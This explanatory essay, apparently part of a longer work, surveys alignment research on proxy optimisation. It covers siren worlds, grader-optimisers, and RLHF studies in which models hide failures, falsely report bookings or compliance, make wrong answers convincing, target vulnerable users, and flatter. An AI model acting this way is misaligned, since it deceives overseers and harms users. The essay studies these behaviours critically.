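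By the theorem, however tight the limit on information, some proxy within it beats the contemporary value at some level of pressure, as long as some of the policies that looked equally good are really better than others. Marklund and colleagues prove this using a faint copy of true utility with random noise added. Making the copy fainter reduces the information it contains, but at very low pressure the agent still benefits slightly from it.

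The improvement may be too small to matter. If the robot's proxy were 1% of true utility plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible gain would be less than a millionth. The theorem also doesn't show that every proxy has a useful level of optimisation pressure. If the proxy is true utility multiplied by −1, any pressure makes the outcome worse. Developers restrain their systems with KL penalties and by stopping training early, but the theorem doesn't show how to find a useful level of pressure.

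## Is wanting high marks for a plan the same as wanting a good outcome?

Designers who can't put everything people want into an objective might let people judge the results instead. An AI system could search through possible futures and show the most promising ones to human inspectors, who would make the final decision. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a thought experiment about what such a search would find.

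### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Imagine a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil but has almost no freedom to act. People ask it to design future worlds, and with each design it must supply steps that would really bring that world about. If the inspectors approve a design, that future happens. The AI can do harm only by choosing which worlds to present.

Armstrong argues that this gives the AI enough of a chance. It would design a siren world, which the inspectors find irresistible but which contains terrible suffering where they won't look. Armstrong imagines one that at first seems complicated and rather frightening but hints at something worth exploring. As inspectors explore it, the world seems to confirm their half-formed ideas about the good life, and every doubt they raise ends up looking like further proof that the AI understands them. They could study it for years, feeling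 wiser all the time, and never find the suffering.

The AI can do this because the inspection is much simpler than the world. Armstrong counts everything people might use to judge a future as part of the inspection, including their values, first impressions, statistics and clever tricks for finding out what is really happening. Together these still cover only a tiny part of a universe, and the AI can put the suffering in the rest.

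Armstrong uses the evil AI only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through every possible future will come across them even if its designers meant well. He got the idea from a proposal by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that involved roughly this kind of search.

Siren worlds might still be rare among the worlds that pass inspection, since it is presumably easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and hide it. Armstrong therefore worries about marketing worlds as well. Everything in a marketing world serves to impress the inspector, even if the world hides nothing evil. Its people might, for example, announce their happiness in case somebody is watching from outside, which truly happy people don't do.

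Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on some inspection scale. One looks after a population of happy people who live as they please. The other has puppets that look exactly like people, and can make them do or appear to feel anything. The one with the puppets should win. Adding more inspections doesn't change this, because a search for the highest score will then favour whichever world scores best across all of them.

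### Is the best-looking world worse than the others?

One commenter accepted that the best-looking world probably wouldn't be the best world, but saw no reason to think it would be worse than an ordinary world that passes the same inspection. If looks are unrelated to quality among the worlds that pass, the best-looking one is on average as good as one picked at random. If looks are even a slight guide to quality, it is better on average.

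Another commenter suggested why, among very good worlds, how good a world looks might differ from how good it is. The better a world already is, the harder it is to improve, while the inspectors' biases remain about as easy to exploit. For example, suppose a world's real quality is twice the square root of the resources spent on quality, and every 10 units spent on display add 1 point to how good the world looks. The table shows the best-looking world for each budget.

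| Budget | Spent on display | Apparent quality | Real quality | Real quality with no display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 400 | 300 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 1,010 | 20 | 200 |

With up to 100 units, improving real quality is the best way to look good. Every unit after that goes into display. Real quality ends up far below what was possible, but it never falls, and this commenter also conceded that the best-looking world could still be very good. It would be terrible only if the display replaced something people need, as when puppets replace people.

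Armstrong's reply to the first commenter was about rarity. Suppose 1 world in 10^100 is acceptable and 1 in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10^102 random worlds would find about 100 acceptable ones, with only a 1 in 10^18 chance of including a siren or marketing world. A search through 10^121 worlds would include about ten siren or marketing worlds, and one of them would rank highest. This explains why a wider search favours worlds built to impress, but not why those worlds would be bad, which was the commenter's question.

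The commenter suggested a possible answer, which is that people try to bring about futures they want, so likely futures are probably better than a random selection of possible ones. A search that ignores how likely each future is loses this advantage. That would be a reason to stick to plausible futures, however good or bad they look.

### An agent that wants good evaluations

Some proposals for safe AI have the same structure as Armstrong's inspection. An actor proposes plans, and a grader, which might be a person, a model or a procedure, scores them. Developers try to find a good grader and then train the actor to propose plans that the grader scores highly. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, calls this grader-optimisation when the actor ultimately wants high scores. He argued in 2022 that developers should give up on it.

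In Turner's main example, people want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. Suppose the actor has two plans.

| Plan | Grader's estimate | What the actor expects |
|---|---|---|
| Mine a proven deposit | 100 diamonds | 100 diamonds |
| Follow a long plan with a hidden flaw | 1,000 diamonds | 0 diamonds |

An actor that wanted diamonds would mine the deposit, but one that wants high estimates follows the flawed plan, even though it knows the plan will produce no diamonds. If the actor had also missed the flaw, it would have chosen the flawed plan whichever of the two it wanted, and this would be an ordinary case of the optimiser's curse. But a grader-optimiser has a reason to look for such flaws, and a more capable one will find more of them.

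A better grader helps only if the actor can't find a flaw in it. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

The household robot tampers with something physical when it tapes over its lens, but the actor doesn't have to. The grade could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the actor can't bribe or drug him, but it can still search for a plan that would fool him.

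Turner thinks it is misleading to call such a grade a slightly inaccurate proxy. A person fanatical about diamonds who became superintelligent would produce a great many of them, whether they cared about pink diamonds or white ones, but Turner expects that a superintelligent AI that wanted high evaluations of diamond plans would produce none. The problem remains even when graders know what they want. Someone who grades plans for picking five flowers knows what five flowers are, but the actor can still look for a plan that confuses them.

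The design also makes its parts work against each other, since the grader tries to resist the actor's attempts to fool it. Turner borrows a comparison to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

Turner accepts that there are exceptions. No plan could fool a grader that gives 1 to a single exact way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else. An actor that can choose only among a few simple actions also has little room for tricks. But people want AI systems to find plans that people couldn't have specified themselves, and a list of approved plans doesn't help with that.

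### The evaluation-child and the value-child

Turner also imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can choose what he will care about. She could make him an evaluation-child, who cares about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or a value-child, who cares about working hard and behaving well.

The evaluation-child has a reason to study his mother's weaknesses. If she finds the gym teacher attractive and so overrates any plan that involves the gym, he should spend more time there. She could make him work hard however clever he becomes only if she judged every plan he could think of well enough to give her highest rating to one in which he works hard.

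In Turner's example, the value-child's friends start talking about a video game on his first day at school. He predicts that he will keep thinking about the game during maths and learn less, so he brings up a homework problem as an excuse and walks away. He made and judged this plan because he wanted to pay attention in class, not because he wanted a plan that he would judge highly.

The value-child can still make terrible mistakes. One commenter imagined him reading popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agrees that this could happen. But the value-child would be glad if somebody pointed out the mistake in time, whereas the evaluation-child is looking for plans that his mother will mistakenly approve.

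### Planning without comparing every plan

Turner argues that intelligent agents needn't compare every available plan, as an expected-utility maximiser does. There are too many plans to compare, so a real agent has to choose which ones to think about.

In Turner's sketch, a diamond-making agent starts with a plan to do nothing. It thinks of five changes to the plan and adopts the first that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement.

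A more reflective agent could also choose what to think about based on where each line of thought is likely to lead. Suppose the agent considered imagining, in detail, a being persuasive enough to talk the agent into creating that being. The agent could foresee that this would lead to few diamonds, and work on its methods of making diamonds instead.

Turner thinks such an agent is more likely to outperform a rival that compares every plan than to lose out to it, because the rival would waste effort defending its judgement against the most misleading plans imaginable.

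Rohin Shah, who founded the Alignment Newsletter, replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make an agent safer. Those plans aren't random, and the process that produced them may have selected strongly for the wrong thing. Small risks also add up. Suppose 1 in a million of the plans that occur to an agent would fool it. If it considers five plans for each decision, its chance of meeting one is only 1 in 200,000 per decision, but more than 99% over a million decisions. Turner's case therefore depends on the agent's habits of thought making such plans extremely rare, or on the agent recognising them.

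### Do an agent's values have to be exactly right?

Turner also denies that a small error in an agent's values would ruin everything. On this view, a value is a collection of influences on someone's decisions in particular situations. A person who values sweets might reach for them on sight, make plans to get some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. They would still value sweets if they didn't salivate. Turner thinks there is probably no single function in the person's head that a search could maximise to produce a future full of sweets. The person's values guide their decisions, and nothing searches for plans that exploit flaws in those values.

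Turner's other argument is that if his brother, who presumably cares about him imperfectly, became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a lot that Turner values. This expectation would be wrong if strong optimisation turned every imperfect value into a disaster. The argument resembles Carlsmith's point about differences between people and has a similar weakness as a guide to AI, because brothers share their biology and much of their upbringing. Turner also can only imagine what his brother would do as a superintelligence.

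Shah replied that a missing habit is the wrong kind of error to worry about. Developers might reward an agent for putting a picture of diamonds in front of a camera, because they thought the diamonds were real. Or they might reward it for thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, which led to diamonds in training, and later find it filling the universe with clear quartz. Shah's version of the value-child is an "almost-value-child" who values challenging things that require hard work. He enrols in increasingly hard courses and his grades keep falling, but he never tries to fool his mother.

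A grader-optimiser manipulates its grader if the grader isn't good enough, while an agent with its own values, if those aren't good enough, competes with people for resources and spends them on something people don't want. Shah is concerned with what happens in the world rather than with what the agent cares about, and challenged Turner's defenders to describe a disaster that a grader-optimiser would cause and that had no equally likely counterpart for an agent with its own values.

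*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes Turner's plan for instilling a value. Developers would get an AI system to value diamonds early in training, then make sure it kept valuing them until it was capable enough to protect its own values. In December 2022, Turner added that the plan doesn't aim for an agent that cares only about diamonds, which seems extremely hard to get. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the plan would work. Soares expected the agent to come to value various things that had correlated with reward in training, and thought that whatever best satisfied those values probably wouldn't be diamond.

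One of Turner's defenders argued that grader-optimisation has an extra way to fail. Developers have to give the agent the motivation they intended with either design, but with a grader they also have to make sure that nothing the agent thinks of can fool the grader.

Shah thinks instilling the right value and building a good grader both depend on judging accurately what an AI system is doing. Developers must be able to tell diamonds from pictures of diamonds to instil the right value, and if they can, they already have a good grader. Shah admits this argument is loose. Accuracy of 80% might be enough to instil a value, while a grader under constant attack might need 99%.

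That gap could matter a great deal, because a grader-optimiser has a reason to seek out the cases its developers would misjudge, and a single bad error could do serious damage. An agent that values diamonds has no such reason, so occasional errors in training might do little damage.

Shah pointed out that a grader can be unsure whether people prefer diamonds or sapphires, and can give high marks to a plan that helps them work it out, whereas developers who instil a value directly have to decide what to reward during training. A grader could also examine the reasoning behind a plan, and reject any plan that would make the actor much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. Turner's defender still preferred to instil values directly but agreed that this wasn't obviously the better approach.

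### Diamonds and liemonds

Two commenters argued at length about whether an agent with slightly wrong values would discover where those values are wrong. Their exchange is under *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a forum post about whether there is any reason to expect a system to attack its own safety properties.

The first commenter imagined "liemonds", fake diamonds that take far fewer resources to make than real ones. Because of a flaw in training, the agent's value function counts them as diamonds. If the same resources would make either 1,000 diamonds or a million liemonds, a capable agent will make the liemonds. It doesn't need to study its own mind or want to cheat anyone to do this, because the plan is very good by its own standards.

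The second commenter, who shared Turner's view, replied that the agent is trying to get diamonds, not a high number from its value function. According to the commenter, it will do what worked in training, such as studying geology or asking how diamonds are made, and this will lead it to diamonds. Making liemonds takes a different process, which the agent has no particular reason to investigate. The agent also gets better at finding real diamonds as it finds more of them.

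The first commenter thought this underestimated how inventive an intelligent agent would be. Someone who wants to save lives may decide to freeze people's heads so that computers can one day run their minds. People's concern for life evolved when this was impossible, but a clever person can still think of it and sincerely believe that it counts as saving lives. The agent's habits might steer it away from most ways of making liemonds, leaving, say, 5 instead of 1,000, but an optimiser is good at finding rare options.

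The same commenter described two ways an agent that wants a million dollars might fool itself. It could tamper with its own mind so that it believed it had the money. Judging by its present values, it would reject this plan, because it can predict that there would be no money. Or it could print counterfeit notes. If its values really do count these as money, it has no objection to printing them. Turner's point about reflective agents applies only to the tampering, because an agent has reason to avoid what it would itself regard as a mistake, and only other people regard the counterfeiting as one.

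The two commenters agreed that an agent that chooses among possible futures as the Boltzmann optimiser does needs a utility function that is reliable for every future it might consider. But the second commenter objected that no competent agent would plan like that. A realistic agent, in their view, would get its ideas from a generator that had learned from plans that worked, and then pick one of the best.

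For comparison, the second commenter imagined taking 10,000 pictures from a program trained to generate realistic faces and keeping the five that an unreliable face detector scored highest. Some meaningless patterns would score higher, but the generator would hardly ever produce them, so the commenter would bet that all five were faces. The first commenter agreed but pointed out that choosing one picture in 10,000 is only a modest amount of selection, about 13 bits. This is safe only if finding a picture that fools the detector takes more than 13 bits of selection.

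### What makes an agent a grader-optimiser?

Part of the dispute is about definitions. The agent in Turner's sketch keeps a change to its plan if it predicts more diamonds with the change than without it. Shah asked why this doesn't make the agent a grader-optimiser, with its own prediction as the grader.

Turner answered that the agent uses the prediction to choose plans but doesn't aim at the prediction. Turner would turn it into a grader-optimiser by having it predict how high its diamond estimate will be instead of how many diamonds there will be. Its ideas would also have to come from experience with estimates, so that it naturally came up with ways to raise them. But Turner admitted to having no satisfactory general definition and relying on examples.

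Shah thought a useful definition had to include agents that developers might really produce by training on human approval, exclude Turner's diamond-making agent, and give a reason to think the included agents were more dangerous than Turner's. Shah was not convinced that any of Turner's definitions did all three.

Another commenter distinguished the claim that people do whatever seems to them like a good idea, which is close to true by definition, from the claim that people try to get the feeling that their ideas are good. The second claim is true only of an unusual kind of hedonist, like a man Turner describes who studies neuroscience to get better at deluding himself that he owns diamonds. Turner did not dispute this distinction. It implies that "the agent optimises its value function" is true of almost any agent if read in the first sense, but of very few if read in the second.

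The rest of the dispute is about how minds work, and better definitions wouldn't settle it. A capable agent might think mostly in the ways that training rewarded, or it might search widely enough to discover liemonds. Its idea of a diamond might differ from ours only as much as one brother's values differ from the other's, or it might include clear quartz. Turner's optimism depends on the first possibility being true in at least one of these cases, and it applies only to agents that don't compare every possible plan. An expected-utility maximiser that does compare them all, and whose utility function counts liemonds as diamonds, will make liemonds even though it isn't trying to get a high evaluation from anyone.

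## When does a proxy maximiser gain by persuading its judges?

An agent whose proxy is human approval can raise its score by doing better work or by changing the judge's mind. It will choose its words, like its other actions, for their effect on the score. Armstrong's siren worlds are an extreme case, but the incentive doesn't depend on superintelligence, and a model with two quantities is enough to show it.

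### Ten hours of work and persuasion

Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between working (a hours) and persuading the judge (b hours). The true value of the result is √a, and the judge's approval is √a + 1.5√b.

Approval is highest when a little more time on either activity would add the same amount. Work adds approval at a rate of 1/(2√a) per hour and persuasion at 1.5/(2√b), so at the best split b is 2.25 times a. The agent works for about 3.1 hours and spends the other 6.9 on persuasion. This produces a true value of 1.75, compared with 3.16 if the agent had worked for all ten hours.

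The 1.5 in the formula measures how strongly persuasion affects the judge. Other strengths give other splits:

| Strength of persuasion | Hours of work | True value | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2.83 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.75 | 5.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Someone who saw only the approval scores would think the agent in the last row was the best of the five.

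The incentive to persuade disappears if the judge sees the result and scores only that. Checking only some of the time also helps. If the judge inspects the result half the time and scores it at its true value on those occasions, the average strength of persuasion falls to 0.75 and the agent works for 6.4 hours. If the judge inspects it nine times in ten, the agent works for 9.8 hours.

Persuasion also has to add more points than the same time spent on work. The square root makes the first few minutes of persuasion extremely effective, so this agent always does some. If each hour of persuasion added 0.1 points instead, the agent would do none, because even its tenth hour of work adds about 0.16.

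A proxy maximiser can still gain by persuading a judge who knows about the persuasion. A judge who expects 6.9 hours of it could make the scores accurate by subtracting 3.95 points from each, but subtracting the same amount from every plan's score doesn't change which plan scores highest. If the agent spent all ten hours working instead, its score would fall from 1.75 to −0.79.

Persuasion in this model, like display in the earlier example of the best-looking worlds, wastes resources but does no other damage. Real persuasion can do direct harm, for example when a false report stops somebody from fixing a fault. It can also do good, for example when a clear explanation raises a judge's opinion of work that deserved it.

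### Judges who see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) separates informing from misleading by comparing the true value with the value a judge would infer from what they can see. Behaviour is misleading if it increases the judge's average overestimate or underestimate, and informative if it reduces either.

Lang and colleagues study RLHF when the agent sees everything and the judges don't. A judge who sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest, but standard RLHF interprets the judge's choices as if the judge had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that, if comparisons are unlimited and the same events always produce the same observations, the best policy under the learned reward is the one whose results look best to the judges.

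One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the judges see only a log file. The following numbers are made up for illustration. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, not trying is worth 0, a failure that appears in the log is worth −1, and a failure that the agent hides is worth −3, because nobody knows to fix it. When the log is empty, the judges assign probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the agent not having tried.

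| Policy | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and report failures | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Try, and hide failures | 0.5 | 2 − 1.5p |
| Don't try | 0 | −3p |

Hiding failures looks best whenever p is below 1/3, so a trusting judge trains the agent to hide them. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this example, the trained agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

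More suspicious judges would prevent this, but suspicion causes other problems. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long log that people would rather not read. If judges assume that no message means the agent did nothing, they train it to produce the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent corrects the judges' underestimate but makes the real outcome worse. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

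They call the opposite fault deceptive inflation, in which the agent gains approval while increasing the judge's overestimate of its performance. Their main theorem shows that a policy that maximises approval but isn't truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise approval.

The proof compares the approval maximiser with the policy that maximises true value. A policy's value to the judge equals its true value plus the judge's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The approval maximiser has a higher value to the judge and a lower true value, so on average the judge must overestimate it more or underestimate it less, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

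The agent would have no incentive to persuade its judges if they knew exactly which policy it was following and reasoned perfectly about its likely results. This demands much more of the judges than the fixed deduction of 3.95 points, because they would have to learn about every change of policy and revise their scores to match. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

They also tried a version of the training method that accounts for what the judges could and couldn't see. It chose the right policy in three of four simulated tests where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth test, the judges' choices didn't contain the necessary information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can show that judges would prefer one setting to the other.

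### Judges whose preferences can change

The judges in those examples have fixed preferences, and the agent affects only what they believe. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider agents that can also change what people want.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up the ratings as Bob gives them, its total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. A system that maximises this total and plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him.

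Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple world without chance, in which an agent can change a person's preferences once and irreversibly. If the best average rating per step is higher after the change than without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will make the change, even if this lowers its ratings at first, because it has time to make up the loss.

A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so the incentive to show it is strongest for a system that ignores later effects. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

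Another possible solution is to score everything by Bob's original preferences. This works if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way and convert him back if he ever loses interest. This approach can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored outcomes by his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

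Scoring everything by Bob's final preferences is even worse. The system would then convert him even if it had only one step, because the converted Bob would approve. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles this, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

They compare eight objectives. Each either permits influence people might not want or is so cautious that the system often shouldn't do anything. Their own proposal is one of the cautious ones. It permits influence only if every one of the person's possible preferences would favour the results over those of the system doing nothing. Good teaching might pass this test, but in Bob's case only inaction does.

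We can't tell from the numbers alone which kinds of influence are legitimate. If the unpleasant first step were a week of exercise instead of a conspiracy theory, many people would be glad the system had insisted. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence look desirable.

### Rewards that depend only on text

An AI assistant can also gain approval by describing work it didn't do. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open 50 files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then processes them all with a single command. Shin presents a theorem that such gaps between words and actions are "structurally inevitable" when training rewards only text.

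The theorem makes three assumptions:

- What the user wants depends on what the assistant does.
- The reward depends only on what the assistant writes.
- The same text can accompany different actions.

Shin concludes that the assistant will, on average, claim to follow procedures more often than it does.

The assumptions do show that the reward gives the assistant no reason to open the files individually. Two assistants that write the same report get the same reward, even if only one of them followed the procedure. But the reward doesn't favour the shortcut either. One step of Shin's proof constructs an assistant that behaves better and still earns the highest possible reward.

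Shin derives a gap between promises and behaviour from indifference by also assuming that training rewards promises to follow procedures and that behaviour drifts towards whatever takes the least effort. Both assumptions are plausible, and even a slight penalty for using extra time would favour the shortcut. But the proof doesn't justify them, so it doesn't establish that the gap is inevitable.

The other assumptions can also fail. If the report has to list errors that only a careful reader would find, its text is evidence that the assistant did the work. And if the reward depends on a record of the assistant's actions, the theorem doesn't apply.

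Shin's experiments used six models from 2024 and 2025. In 60 sessions with the plainest wording of the request, the models never opened a file individually, but in at least 90% of the sessions they claimed to have complied. When the wording ruled out reading files in batches, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. In other tests, the models nearly always obeyed an instruction to record a reason for each decision (97%) but rarely masked personal data before analysing it (4%).

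In another 30 sessions, a single correction was enough to make the assistant follow the procedure every time, which makes the gap hard to describe as inevitable. The experiments also don't compare models before and after training on text-only rewards, so they can't show that those rewards caused the gap.

However, the gap was hard to see from the text. Nine people read the assistants' replies without seeing the records of what the assistants did, and the majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the assistant had followed the procedure. Automatic checks of the records were at least 95% accurate.

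### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Wen and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Each story question had two possible answers, and the model had to argue for the one it chose. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. The judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which outputs came from the trained model.

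| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward learned from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward learned for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. The models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less.

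Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this work, but they found serious problems in its code. They describe these in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. During training, the code cut each story to about a tenth of the average length. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text wasn't enough to find the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

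In the ten-hour model, these problems are a case where time spent on work doesn't raise the score. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so the only way to raise the score was to produce more persuasive arguments.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the story task with the general reward, this time giving both models the full stories and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human judgements or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

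The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It still shows that a model trained to score well with an uninformed reward model can produce arguments that also fool people who have the whole story but little time. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive to mislead is in practice, but they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates one.

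### Learning which users to mislead

Developers can also train a chatbot on ratings from its users, which cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, starting from a small chatbot that had already had safety training. In four settings, another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies.

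Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error they couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In a setting that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits because the simulated users rewarded it.

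Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave the others appropriate advice. Encouraging harmful habits in everyone would have pleased 2 users in 100 and put off the other 98, but by telling users apart the chatbot could please all 100. A chatbot can't usually do this with paid raters, because it has no information about the person who will rate a particular answer.

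This kind of targeting is difficult to detect. The chatbots often did no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though adding them improved the chatbots' test scores. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot began to discourage people from booking at all.

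The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and decided what the simulated users would reward. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot trained this way can learn to exploit vulnerable users if there are any and it can recognise them. It doesn't show how many real users are like this or how they would rate such replies.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

Something similar but milder has happened with real products. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its chatbot too flattering. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), OpenAI said that training had given too much weight to short-term signs of what users liked.

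The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three datasets in which people chose between two chatbot answers. The two answers were often equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third.

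Much of this agreement was deserved, because the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the results varied by dataset. In ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In ratings from five countries, the less agreeable answer was preferred slightly more often, by 2 points.

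Strong optimisation can turn a weak preference into a large effect. Shapira and colleagues show that RLHF makes a model more sycophantic when agreeing answers are more common among high-reward answers. Suppose that when a user is wrong, judges choose an agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the agreeing answer's reward is then about 0.2 higher. The table shows how often the trained model agrees with a false claim under the same KL penalty as in Gans's example, where optimisation pressure is 1/λ.

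| Optimisation pressure | Model that agreed 20% of the time | Model that agreed 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 93% | 5% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 75% |

Shapira and colleagues note that training has little to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with false claims, but the last column shows that this protects the model only up to a point. They also show that even when corrections earn a higher average reward, strong optimisation will favour a few agreeing answers if their rewards are extremely high, as it favoured answer C in Gans's example.

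In one set of experiments, agreeing with a false claim earned a higher reward than correcting it for a substantial share of prompts, and this difference changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up. The researchers attribute the difference to bias in the judges' choices, since optimisation can strengthen such a bias but can't create one. If the reward came from a reliable proof checker or a complete set of program tests, agreeing with a false claim would earn nothing.

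Language models show some sycophancy before any training on approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from those trained only to predict text to finished chatbots. When a prompt included a person's wrong answer, even the models trained only to predict text moved towards it, and they moved further if the person was a professor than if they were unreliable.

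Approval can't be the whole reason models give way in conversation. Yao and colleagues let each model answer a question and then objected without giving a reason. The models trained only on text mostly kept their answers. Every version with later training abandoned correct answers more often, however confident it had been, and some of those versions had only been trained to imitate example conversations, not yet on preferences.

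Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that developers can also increase sycophancy without further training. When they gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message, as a chatbot with a memory might, the models' rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. They also trained a small model with AI judges, and its rate was only 3 points higher when they emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony in the judges' instructions than when they played them down. The researchers had picked those values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

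## Can an agent with the wrong objective be persuaded to change it?

An AI system clever enough to outwit its judges should also be able to understand an explanation of what they really want, but if it is an expected-utility maximiser, telling it that its objective is wrong won't change that objective. The agent ranks plans by Σ P(o given a) × U(o). What people tell it can change P, its view of where a plan will lead, but not U, the value it assigns to each outcome, because U isn't one of the agent's beliefs.

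Suppose the household robot's owner explains that taping over the lens leaves the floor filthy. The robot already knew that, so the explanation doesn't stop it from taping the lens. It would be more effective to convince the robot that tape stays on only 70% of the time. The expected score for taping would then fall from 0.95 to 0.7, and the robot would clean instead, for an expected score of 0.8. A threat can work in the same way. If the robot believes that the owner will check the lens on half of all evenings and remove any tape, the expected score for taping is only 0.475. But the robot still wants an image without dirt, and it will go back to taping once it finds stickier tape or learns that the owner is away.

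### No argument convinces every possible mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that no moral argument, however good, would persuade every possible mind, though many people feel that a good enough one should. A mind is a physical system, and if one mind agrees with an argument, somebody could build a nearly identical one that disagrees. He imagines a mind in which a transistor would output +3 volts to accept an argument, but a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor beneath it and sets the output to −3 volts, so the mind rejects the argument.

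An AI can judge its program only by using that program. Yudkowsky thinks people still expect arguments to change its objective because they picture a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reads the program and can refuse to follow it.

The same is true of reasoning about facts. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, a standard rule gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. A mind that started with different assumptions about the barrel could apply Bayes' rule correctly and get 2/7. Yudkowsky says that removing every assumption from a mind would produce a rock rather than an impartial judge.

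The possibility of a mind that isn't open to moral argument doesn't show that moral arguments can't be compelling. As one reader pointed out, people who call a mathematical proof compelling don't mean that it would convince a pocket calculator. The possibility of such a mind also doesn't settle the practical question, which is whether the minds that developers are likely to build will be open to moral argument.

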